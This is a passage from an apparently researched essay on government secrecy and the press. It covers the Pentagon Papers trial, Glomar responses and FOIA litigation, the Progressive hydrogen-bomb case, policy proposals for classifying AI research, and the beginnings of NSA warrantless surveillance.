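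The *Times* won its case, but it published nothing from the study for 15 days while the courts considered whether it could. Justice Brennan wrote that judges should never have issued even the temporary orders, but most of the justices did not adopt this view. Wide distribution of the documents gave the newspapers some practical protection. Justice White doubted that an injunction could still prevent the damage when so many people had them.

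### The trial of Ellsberg and Russo

A Los Angeles grand jury indicted Ellsberg just before the Supreme Court ruled, and a revised indictment later that year added Russo. The two men eventually faced eight counts of espionage, six of theft and one of conspiracy, according to Time. They admitted copying the study. The main legal question was whether the Espionage Act, which prosecutors had mostly used against ordinary spies, also covered an insider who gave secrets to the American press.

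The trial began in January 1973 before Judge Matthew Byrne. In late April prosecutors told him about a White House unit set up to stop leaks, known as the "Plumbers". Nixon had approved it in the week after the first article appeared, and had told its head to find out all he could about Ellsberg's associates and motives. Its members had broken into the office of Ellsberg's former psychiatrist to look for Ellsberg's records. The CIA had lent them disguises and cameras and had written two psychological profiles of Ellsberg.

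Within days, a newspaper also reported that John Ehrlichman, the Nixon aide who supervised the Plumbers, had met Byrne during the trial to discuss making him director of the FBI. Byrne refused to dismiss the case over the meeting. Then the government admitted that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap of Halperin's home telephone. Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported that a year earlier Byrne had demanded an account of all such eavesdropping, and that the tapes and logs had since disappeared from the files of both the FBI and the Justice Department.

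On May 11, after both sides had finished presenting evidence, Byrne dismissed all the charges in a way that barred a retrial. He could instead have declared a mistrial, which would have left the defendants open to a second prosecution, or let the jury reach a verdict and dealt with the misconduct afterwards. "The bizarre events have incurably infected the prosecution of this case," he said, adding that he would have preferred to see the legal issues decided. The defense had asked for an acquittal, so Ellsberg called the outcome "a real partial victory", according to a *Michigan Daily* report preserved by the Bentley Historical Library.

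Ellsberg went free because the White House had committed crimes against him and investigators had lost the evidence. As a result, no jury decided whether he had broken the law, and no appeals court ruled on whether the Espionage Act applied to him. Courts took up that question only in later prosecutions. His case is therefore not proof that an insider can lawfully leak secrets in the public interest.

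### How much harm the leak did

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, filed a sealed brief listing 11 items that the government feared would cause damage if published. He told the justices that he had spent the previous afternoon asking officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the NSA which items worried them most.

The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares each item with the documents, most of which are now public. At least three items depended wholly or partly on the diplomatic volumes, which Ellsberg had never released. The government claimed not to know which volumes the newspapers had, although the *Times* had told readers in its first issue on the study that it did not have the section on secret diplomacy. Another item was about a 1961 allied plan to send troops into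 Laos. By 1971 American law forbade sending ground troops there, and the government later printed the plan in full in its edition of the study.

The brief also warned that publication would reveal a 1967 military memorandum about using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand. The United States had openly threatened China with nuclear weapons several times in the 1950s. In the *Post* case, officials argued that one intercepted North Vietnamese message was too sensitive to print. The reporter George Wilson then revealed that a Senate committee had already published it.

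The Archive, a research group that works to get government records declassified, is unsympathetic to the brief, but most of its objections rest on documents anyone can check. Sims also finds many of the government's claims plainly inadequate, though he thinks a few had substance. Stewart and White, who voted for the newspapers, were convinced that some of the disclosures would do real damage. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, said in October 1971 that four or five countries had formally protested and that allies would be less willing to confide in American diplomats. Such harm is hard to confirm or rule out because a foreign official who decides to say less leaves no record of it.

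Griswold later came to agree with the newspapers about the danger. The Hill's *The morality of government secrecy versus transparency* recounts that in a 1989 *Washington Post* article, "Secrets Not Worth Keeping", he wrote that publication had not threatened national security. He also wrote that officials classify most secrets to avoid embarrassment, a line that Tom Blanton of the National Security Archive still quotes. In his 1992 memoirs he conceded that there was "probably not adequate ground for an injunction" and called the affair "a tempest in a teapot".

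This is strong evidence, because Griswold had every reason to defend his own case, but it isn't a full assessment of the damage. By his own account, he had argued the *Post* case in the appeals court without having seen even the outside of the Papers. He also didn't think the courts had acted properly. He argued that with more time the two sides might have discovered that the newspapers lacked the dangerous material, and the government might have dropped the case. Sims answers that the government never asked Gurfein for more time, and that a Defense Department official had been reviewing the study since Fulbright's request in 1969.

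On Griswold's explanation, the lack of harm was also partly due to Ellsberg, who had withheld from the newspapers the volumes that most worried the government. The material they did receive was historical, with nothing later than 1968. The lack of harm is therefore much weaker evidence about a leak of current plans or technical details, or about a source who hands over everything.

### The war and public trust

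Ellsberg wanted to change policy in Vietnam and, after that, to make Congress, the courts and the public less tolerant of executive secrecy. The evidence that he shortened the war is thin. By 1970, polls showed that most Americans thought military involvement had been a mistake, and by June 1971 Nixon was already withdrawing troops. The study ended before Nixon took office, so it could not expose his own decisions. James Oakes, an appeals judge who had heard the *Times* case, wrote in 1982 that publication had played an important role in ending the war "some four years later", but many other causes could have contributed in that time.

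The effect on trust in the government is easier to believe, but hard to measure. Kobrick concludes that the disclosure deepened the public's existing distrust over Vietnam and secrecy. The documents provided official records of what people had suspected. In September 1971 the government declassified most of the study and published it in 12 volumes.

The largest political consequence came from Nixon's reaction to the leak. Two of the Plumbers, E. Howard Hunt and G. Gordon Liddy, later planned the June 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters at the Watergate complex, and Nixon resigned in August 1974 after trying to cover up the White House's part in it. The Papers contained nothing about his presidency. If he had ignored them, as he was first inclined to do, they might have damaged mainly his predecessors' reputations.

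## The Glomar response and Freedom of Information lawsuits

Three months after newspapers began printing the Pentagon Papers, the government declassified most of the study. But when a CIA secret reached the press in 1975, the agency refused for two years to confirm what newspapers had reported, and the wording of its refusal became a standard answer to requests for government records.

### The ship and the burglary

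In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank about 1,500 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up, but American intelligence found the wreck more than three miles down. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes the plan to lift it with a giant claw lowered from a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The billionaire Howard Hughes posed as the ship's owner and claimed it was mining minerals from the seabed. In the summer of 1974 the ship worked over the wreck for more than a month, often with Soviet vessels watching. The submarine broke apart on the way up and a section fell back to the seabed, so the CIA began planning a second trip.

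The exposure began with a burglary rather than a leak by a disgruntled insider. In June 1974, burglars broke into the offices of a Hughes company and took a document linking Hughes, the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI for help, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search set off rumors among reporters. On February 7, 1975, the *Los Angeles Times* published a garbled account that, according to Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch*, placed the submarine in the Atlantic.

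Time's *Show and Tell?* reported that the CIA persuaded the paper's editor to move the story to page 18 in later editions. CIA director William Colby then telephoned or visited other editors and asked them to hold it. He argued that the Soviets seemed not to have noticed and that the ship was due to go back that summer. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the three television networks and others agreed to wait until someone else broke the story. The Harvard Crimson's *It's All in the Family* counted 11 news organizations that agreed to wait, and found their silence stranger than the submarine story itself.

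The arrangement lasted less than six weeks. The columnist Jack Anderson ignored Colby's appeals and broadcast the story on March 18, and the others quickly followed. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the site, and the White House canceled the second trip. The damage is much easier to see than with the Pentagon Papers, and the public gained less, since the project targeted a foreign navy, not American voters.

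### "Neither confirm nor deny"

The next day, President Ford's advisers discussed what to say. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story, and Colby wanted to stay silent. Colby won, according to Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog. He was thinking of the American U-2 spy flights. In his memoirs he recalled that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had long known about them, and canceled a summit only after President Eisenhower publicly admitted approving one.

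Harriet Ann Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, asked the CIA for its records of attempts to keep the story out of the press, including Colby's telephone calls. The agency replied that American involvement could "neither be confirmed nor denied", and that the existence of any such records was itself secret. This kind of refusal is now called a Glomar response.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a trial judge ruled for the CIA after reading two secret affidavits, or sworn statements. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1976) reversed that decision for the appeals court. Phillippi had conceded that the government may sometimes refuse to say whether records exist, so Wright did not have to decide that point. He held that before a judge could consider secret evidence, the CIA had to explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, and let Phillippi challenge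 the explanation. Although the CIA lost the appeal, lawyers still cite the case as the origin of the Glomar response. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* does so in describing a dispute that began in 2023.

By then the government had disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. In 1977 the Carter administration admitted that the CIA had run the project and had lobbied the press. The agency acknowledged having 154 records of the kind Phillippi had requested. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four.

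She sued for the rest and lost. In the second *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1981) suggested that the submarine might be a fallback cover story the CIA had prepared in case the mining story failed. If the agency confirmed true stories and kept quiet about false ones, foreign analysts could infer from its silence which stories were false. He wrote that even if nothing remained to hide, "that itself may be worth hiding".

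Wilkey was right that an agency has to give the same answer whether a story is true or false, or its refusals will reveal which stories are true. But he also treated a passage in the French edition of Colby's memoirs, which had apparently escaped the CIA's cuts, as possible disinformation. On that reasoning, no leak could ever establish whether a story was true. The submarine story was true, and more than 30 years after the press exposed the project, the CIA released a 50-page internal history of it in response to a request described in the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian*.

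### From request to courtroom

The Freedom of Information Act, which President Johnson signed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. It has 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court.

Two exemptions matter most for secret programs. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the National Security Act's provision on "intelligence sources and methods". An agency can win a lawsuit by showing that either exemption applies.

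In an ordinary case, the agency searches its files, releases what it can and gives the court an index of what it withheld and why. In a Glomar case, it submits an affidavit explaining why confirming or denying that the records exist would reveal a protected fact. It need not search its files or produce an index.

The agency formally has the burden of proof, and the judge is supposed to decide the case afresh, but in practice judges defer heavily to the agency. In *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson explained that courts give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit on national security. They accept it if it is reasonably specific, if nothing in the record contradicts it or shows bad faith, and if the justification appears "logical" or "plausible". A requester will struggle to contradict an affidavit about files that nobody outside the agency has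 seen.

In the *Wolf* case, Paul Wolf, a historical researcher who represented himself, asked for CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The CIA would not say whether it had any. It argued that an answer could show foreign governments whom it had watched or recruited, and could discourage potential sources who feared exposure decades later. The court found this plausible even though Gaitán had been dead for half a century.

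### Official acknowledgment

A requester can still win by showing that the government has already disclosed the fact it wants to keep secret. The test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a case about a Basque exile who disappeared in New York in 1956. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released, must match it, and must have become public through "an official and documented disclosure". Wolf partly met this test because the CIA's director, speaking to Congress in 1948, had quoted dispatches that mentioned Gaitán. The appeals court sent that part of the case back to the trial judge.

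A newspaper story fails the last requirement, however accurate it is. The D.C. Circuit (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington that heard all these cases, gave two reasons in *Hoch v. CIA*. Some doubt remains until an official confirms a report, and confirmation can cause diplomatic trouble even when nobody doubts it. Both concerns are real, but they are about foreign governments and do little to explain why a voter should have to pretend not to know something.

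The official must also have authority to speak for the agency. In *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA was not bound by the government personnel office's acknowledgment of a man's relationship with the CIA. A source such as Edward Snowden, who gave NSA documents to reporters in 2013, has no authority to acknowledge anything officially, so a secret document can be widely published and remain officially unconfirmed.

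### Google and the drones

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had attacked it, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. On February 4 two newspapers reported that the company had turned to the NSA for help. The same day the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for any agreement with Google and any communications about Gmail's security. The NSA gave a Glomar response.

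The NSA relied on a 1959 statute that protects information about its "activities". Courts have held that the agency does not have to show that disclosure would do harm, because Congress already decided that question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2012), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, ruled that a relationship with any private company is such an activity, and that even an unsolicited message from Google counted. A former NSA director had written in the *Washington Post* that cooperation with companies like Google was "inevitable", but neither he nor the newspapers could waive the agency's protection.

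Brown worried that companies might not report attacks if the public could read their messages to the NSA. That is a fair reason to protect a victim's request for help. But her ruling also lets the NSA keep secret whether it has a relationship with a company at all, including when the company is helping the agency.

The CIA overreached when it gave a similar response about drones. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested records on the use of drones to kill people. The CIA would not say whether it had any such records, because an answer would show whether it had at least an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes.

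But officials had been talking about the strikes in public. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, had called them "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. In 2012 President Obama defended them in an online forum, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, did so in a speech. In March 2013, in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Chief Judge Merrick Garland of the D.C. Circuit rejected "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The CIA answers to the president, so his statements bind it, unlike those of the personnel office.

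After three years, the ACLU had established that the CIA possessed some documents about drones, but not that the CIA flew drones, and it did not yet have the right to read any of the documents. The agency wanted to fall back on a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it had records but refusing to count or describe them. Garland said this could be justified only in unusual circumstances, with a particularly persuasive affidavit. By August, the U.S. government (2013) was defending such a response.

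Press reports had not been enough to defeat the Glomar response in either case. The ACLU won because senior officials wanted credit for the drone program and had talked about it on the record. An agency can therefore protect its position in court by saying nothing publicly about a program.

### The AI commission

EPIC did better against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to study what the country needed to do about AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission ignored EPIC's request for records and then argued that the Act did not apply to it.

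Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *'Secret' Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019) reported that Congress had made the commission an establishment in the executive branch, and the Act covers such bodies. McFadden compared the government's invitation not to read the statute literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child", a line quoted in EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). Later that month the government told him that the Defense Department would release records within four to six weeks, according to EPIC (2019). He later held that the commission also had to follow the law on open meetings, as Law&Crime reported.

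This case was about whether the Act applied to the commission at all. The NSA and the CIA never disputed that the Act applied to them, and they won or delayed by using its exemptions. The commission's existence and task were also public, so nobody needed a leak to know where to send a request. McFadden's reasoning could help officials who want to avoid the Act. Access Reports (2019) notes that he distinguished the commission from bodies in the Executive Office of the President, which often fall outside the Act because their main function is to advise the president. Officials could put a small group directing secret AI work in that office.

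### How a leak helps a lawsuit

People rarely request records of a program they have never heard of. Phillippi knew what to ask for because reporters had revealed Colby's campaign, and EPIC sent its Google request on the day the newspapers published their stories. The records that came out, in whole or in part, after the *Glomar Explorer* story include 150 of the 154 that the CIA acknowledged in 1977, the agency's internal history, and White House notes of the 1975 discussions about the press. Some might have come out anyway, but the CIA was not offering them before the leak.

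Lawsuits help in return by making officials state their positions under oath. In the drone case, a CIA official swore that nobody in the executive branch had disclosed whether the agency had an interest in the strikes. The ACLU could compare that statement with Panetta's remarks. Documents from the Los Angeles tax case, which had nothing to do with press freedom, gave Phillippi's lawyers evidence that the ship had worked for the government under "commercial" cover.

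### Longer waits and fewer staff

The system has slowed since these cases. The table compares fiscal year 2024 with fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The figures come from the Justice Department's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), except the 2024 share of full grants, which comes from the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

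| Measure, whole government | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Overdue requests at year's end | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Average time for a simple request | 44 days | 49 days |
| Requests granted in full | 12% | 9.5% |

In fiscal 2025 agencies released part of the records in 38 percent of cases, denied about 3 percent outright under an exemption, and reported finding no records in 30 percent. Sixty percent of all requests went to the Department of Homeland Security, so these averages are a poor guide to requests for military or intelligence secrets. The share of Glomar responses is unknown because agencies count them as full denials, as Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) points out.

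*The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal office that mediates these disputes, lists staff cuts of 54 percent at the Education Department and 26 percent at both Commerce and State.

The Energy Department's delays in answering Freedom of Information requests matter for AI because its secretary has called the AI race a second Manhattan Project. Its overdue requests rose from 1,629 to 2,277 in a year, according to NOTUS. In August 2025 the department moved to close requests made before October 2024 unless the requesters wrote to say they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's news roundup *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

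### Asking about a classified AGI project

If a reporter asked several agencies for all records on a classified AGI project, the Energy Department would probably take months and then send unclassified policy papers with passages blacked out. It might also report that it had found nothing, if the officials who handled the request had no access to the compartment. The CIA and the NSA would probably give Glomar responses. Those would not be evidence that the project existed, since both agencies would have reason to give them even if it didn't.

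The NSA would have the strongest position in court. Under the Google ruling, it could refuse to say whether it had ever communicated with a particular AI company. Requesters could not obtain files held only by the company, because the Freedom of Information Act covers the records of federal agencies. The CIA would need to state in an affidavit that an answer would show China how the United States was dividing its money and experts. A judge would very likely find this claim plausible, and it might well be true.

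A reporter could learn from a detailed leak which office and contract to ask about, but the leak would not count as official acknowledgment. A president's boast might count if it was specific enough. The energy secretary's talk of a second Manhattan Project refers to a national race and does not confirm a secret program. Even after a clear admission, the agency could try a "no number, no list" response, in which it concedes that it has records but refuses to count or describe them. The ACLU needed more than three years to establish that the CIA had any documents about drones, and an AGI project could finish in less time.

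## The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb article, 1979

In the *Glomar* and drone cases, the government was protecting its own records, but in 1979 it went to court over a magazine article that a freelance writer had compiled from published material and interviews. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. It did not reveal a hidden program or accuse anyone of breaking the law. The government argued that the explanation was already secret by law when the author wrote it down.

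### Secret from the start

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act. The first version, which Congress passed in 1946, kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information about atomic energy and named the protected information "restricted data", according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. The 1954 version covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it.

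Restricted data is classified automatically, no matter who produces it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protecting. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule would cover a Princeton undergraduate who worked out a bomb design alone. A similar case occurred in 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information and the government classified his work.

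The Atomic Energy Act punishes anyone who discloses restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the country or help a foreign nation. It also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure. The government had no such statute to rely on in the Pentagon Papers case.

### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a campaigner against nuclear weapons who had trained as an Air Force pilot, wrote about energy and weapons for *The Progressive*, a small monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. For his article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", he read public material, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and pieced together what he learned. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* put the article at 3,350 words.

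The government learned of the article from the magazine. According to the findings of Judge Robert Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy on February 27, 1979, and asked it to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided a significant part of it was restricted data. They told the editors they did not want to block the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused. On March 7 its lawyer said it would publish unless the government quickly got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

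Erwin Knoll, the editor, wanted to show that the country's security did not lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Cutting the technical passages would have defeated that purpose, because an article about a secret that anyone could find would have been much less convincing without the secret.

### Warren's reasoning

On March 9 Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication of the restricted data in the article. Both sides then filed sworn statements from scientists. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, said for the government that large parts of the article described the essential design of hydrogen bombs. He did not believe scientists outside the weapons program knew this design. Other scientists wrote, in affidavits the magazine later printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that an independent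 panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and ordinary physics.

Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided it would only add more opinions. After reading the statements, he concluded that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He also thought that assembling scattered facts could reveal something new, because the writer had to recognize which facts mattered and ask the right questions. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

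Warren wrote that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which he took as evidence that the ideas were not easy to find.

He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court or Congress could repair that. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". Ruling for the government was also easier because he could find "no plausible reason" why people needed construction details to debate nuclear policy.

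The argument about irreversible harm is serious, but Warren gave much more weight to the size of the possible catastrophe than to its likelihood. He found that publication could speed up some countries' weapons programs. Several other things would have to go wrong before that led to annihilation, and they would probably take years, yet he ruled that the harm was "direct, immediate and irreparable", as Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case required.

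Warren gave three reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers differently. The papers covered events three to twenty years old. The government had not shown that printing them would do more than cause some embarrassment. And this time a specific statute forbade the disclosure, which he considered the most vital difference. The first and third reasons are stronger than the second, which overstates what happened in 1971, since Stewart and White had believed that some of the disclosures would do real damage.

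The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the two sides to settle. It warned that the same conflict would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, which might one day produce means of destruction that also needed public debate. Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, to negotiate over the deletions. The sides did not agree to this, and he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

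### How the case collapsed

The lawsuit gave away part of what it was meant to protect. If the magazine had published Morland's article without a legal challenge, a foreign scientist reading it could not have known whether Morland had guessed right. After the suit, anyone could read in Warren's published findings that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything already in print. Agencies try to avoid this kind of confirmation by giving Glomar responses, which neither confirm nor deny that requested records exist.

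Other reporters soon tried to find the secret for themselves. Joe Manning of the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries in Wisconsin and Illinois, then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. In a June talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), Knoll said the court order barred him from telling the audience whether Manning's article was accurate. He could say only that the magazine had thought it important enough to use as evidence in its appeal.

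Several more publications printed hydrogen bomb stories while the appeal was pending, according to the textbook chapter *The Evolution of Censorship*. One of them, the Madison newspaper *Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time, and this led the government to drop its case. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

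No appeals court ever decided whether Warren was right, and his decision does not bind other courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case as the only one in which a court squarely addressed born-secret information. The magazine printed its article, but the government kept a statute that a higher court might have struck down. The lack of an appellate ruling may also have helped the press. Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court and noted that many journalists feared the magazine would lose there.

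### Did publication do harm or good?

No public evidence connects Morland's article to any country's hydrogen bomb. The next countries to publicly claim one were India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, long after much more had been published. This doesn't prove the article was harmless, because weapons designers would have no reason to disclose what they had read, and outsiders couldn't tell if the article had saved them a few months. But once Hansen's letter and the other stories were in print, Morland's article can't have added much to the danger.

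Mark and Scher suggest that restricted data may have had some indirect success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, and there have been no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group or other private organization obtaining one. But as they also note, building a nuclear weapon takes materials that the public can't easily get, and controls on plutonium and enriched uranium would have slowed most countries even if every design had been public.

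The dispute drew attention to secrecy rules for people outside government. In December 1980 a House of Representatives committee published *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, with chapters on secret patents, cryptography research by private scholars, and restricted data. Congress nevertheless kept the born-secret rule. Morland still objected to it in a 2005 law review article that Mark and Scher quote. Because restricted data covers the "utilization" of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, he thought the rule removed First Amendment protection from "the only public policy that has ever risked the survival of the nation".

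### A program's existence and its blueprints

When a source reveals that a secret program exists or breaks the law, voters and legislators can act. Instructions for building what the program makes are much less useful to them, but may be very useful to a rival government. Americans already knew that their country had hydrogen bombs, and Morland exposed no abuse in making them. The public-interest case for his article depended on what it demonstrated about secrecy. That was worth demonstrating, but Manning's week in the library also demonstrated much of it.

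Sources and editors can often separate the two kinds of information. Ellsberg withheld four volumes of the Pentagon Papers, and a reporter can write that a weapon has a dangerous fault without printing the design. Similarly, a reporter could reveal that a classified AGI project existed, or that its managers had hidden a failed safety test, without publishing its training methods or its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

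The separation is harder when a technical fact is itself the evidence of wrongdoing. Officials may say a weapon is safe when its design shows otherwise, and an outside expert may not believe the source without seeing some of that design. Morland's complaint about "utilization" raises a related problem. A statute written to protect blueprints can also cover the policy for using the weapon, which voters need to discuss.

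### Proposals for AI

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb could be communicating restricted data, even if it pieced them together from public sources as Morland did. If a company released a model's weights and people could extract such information from them, the weights might be born secret. If the model stayed on the company's servers behind filters, perhaps only its outputs would be. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models. But they doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can get AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to focus on what people do with the information.

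Other writers want to treat AI research more like nuclear research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agenda lists the born-secret doctrine among the precedents to study for protecting the methods used to train powerful models. Mark and Scher consider a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify AI research, including research done outside government. They call the policy "sound" but do not say it should be a priority.

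They also set out the objections. No agency has the power to classify AI research in this way, so Congress would have to grant it. Courts would probably treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, and in September 2025 Mark and Scher thought the government lacked the kind of hard evidence of destruction that it had for nuclear weapons. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which nobody reads to exchange ideas. Enforcement would also be difficult, because people can develop AI on computers they already own or can rent.

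MIRI has also drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would restrict some AI research worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite restricted data as a precedent and acknowledge that applying it to private researchers is "a matter of unresolved constitutionality". Their draft would ban research that moves materially toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but not most applied work, such as medical AI. It would also void nondisclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations to the treaty's members, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The treaty would therefore give insiders an authorized way to report to foreign governments, which American secrecy law does not provide.

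Small projects would still be hard to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models were each developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them to learn whether an idea works at scale. Scher also expects a criminal ban to cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

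The U.S. government is now considering controls on AI cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that AI companies had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and the discussions stayed secret for months. The NSA is weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency could see findings first.

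Such rules would give the government a say over privately discovered knowledge before anyone published it, though they would not make the mathematics born secret. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts said controls on the research would hurt national security. Constantin's headline quotes a blunter objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

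## NSA surveillance: from the 2005 wiretapping story to Snowden

Morland's article explained a weapon that Americans already knew their country had. The two largest disclosures about the NSA revealed programs that few people outside the government had known about and that collected Americans' calls and records. In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the agency was intercepting international calls and emails without court orders. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing NSA documents that Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, had given to reporters. The two cases can be compared closely because the surveillance overlapped. The reporters in 2005 relied mainly on what officials told them, while those in 2013 had documents, which made the stories harder to hold back and easier to use in court.

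### A program that bypassed the court

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needs an order from the secret FISA court to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether his agency could do more against terrorism, and Hayden said it could not under existing law. That October, President Bush authorized the NSA to conduct surveillance without court orders, and he renewed the authorization about every 45 days. *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes these events.

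The NSA intercepted calls and emails into and out of the United States when it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also collected records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk, which the government did not officially admit until 2013. Before each renewal of the program, analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. The first analysts did not know what the assessment was for. Tenet's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally from the White House, recommending that the surveillance go ahead.

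Bush personally decided which lawyers and other officials outside the surveillance program could know about it. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew. One of them, John Yoo, wrote all the legal opinions, and his own supervisor learned of this work from the news. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly meant FISA to limit the president's power to protect national security. He did not mention a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. The limits on access had kept out the colleagues who would normally have caught this mistake. The department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer.

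By March 2004, Yoo's successors at the Justice Department had concluded that parts of the program had no legal basis, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve its renewal. Two White House officials then went to the hospital room of Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, to get his signature, but he would not sign. Bush renewed the program anyway, and Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. Within a week, Bush agreed to modify or stop the activities that the department considered unlawful.

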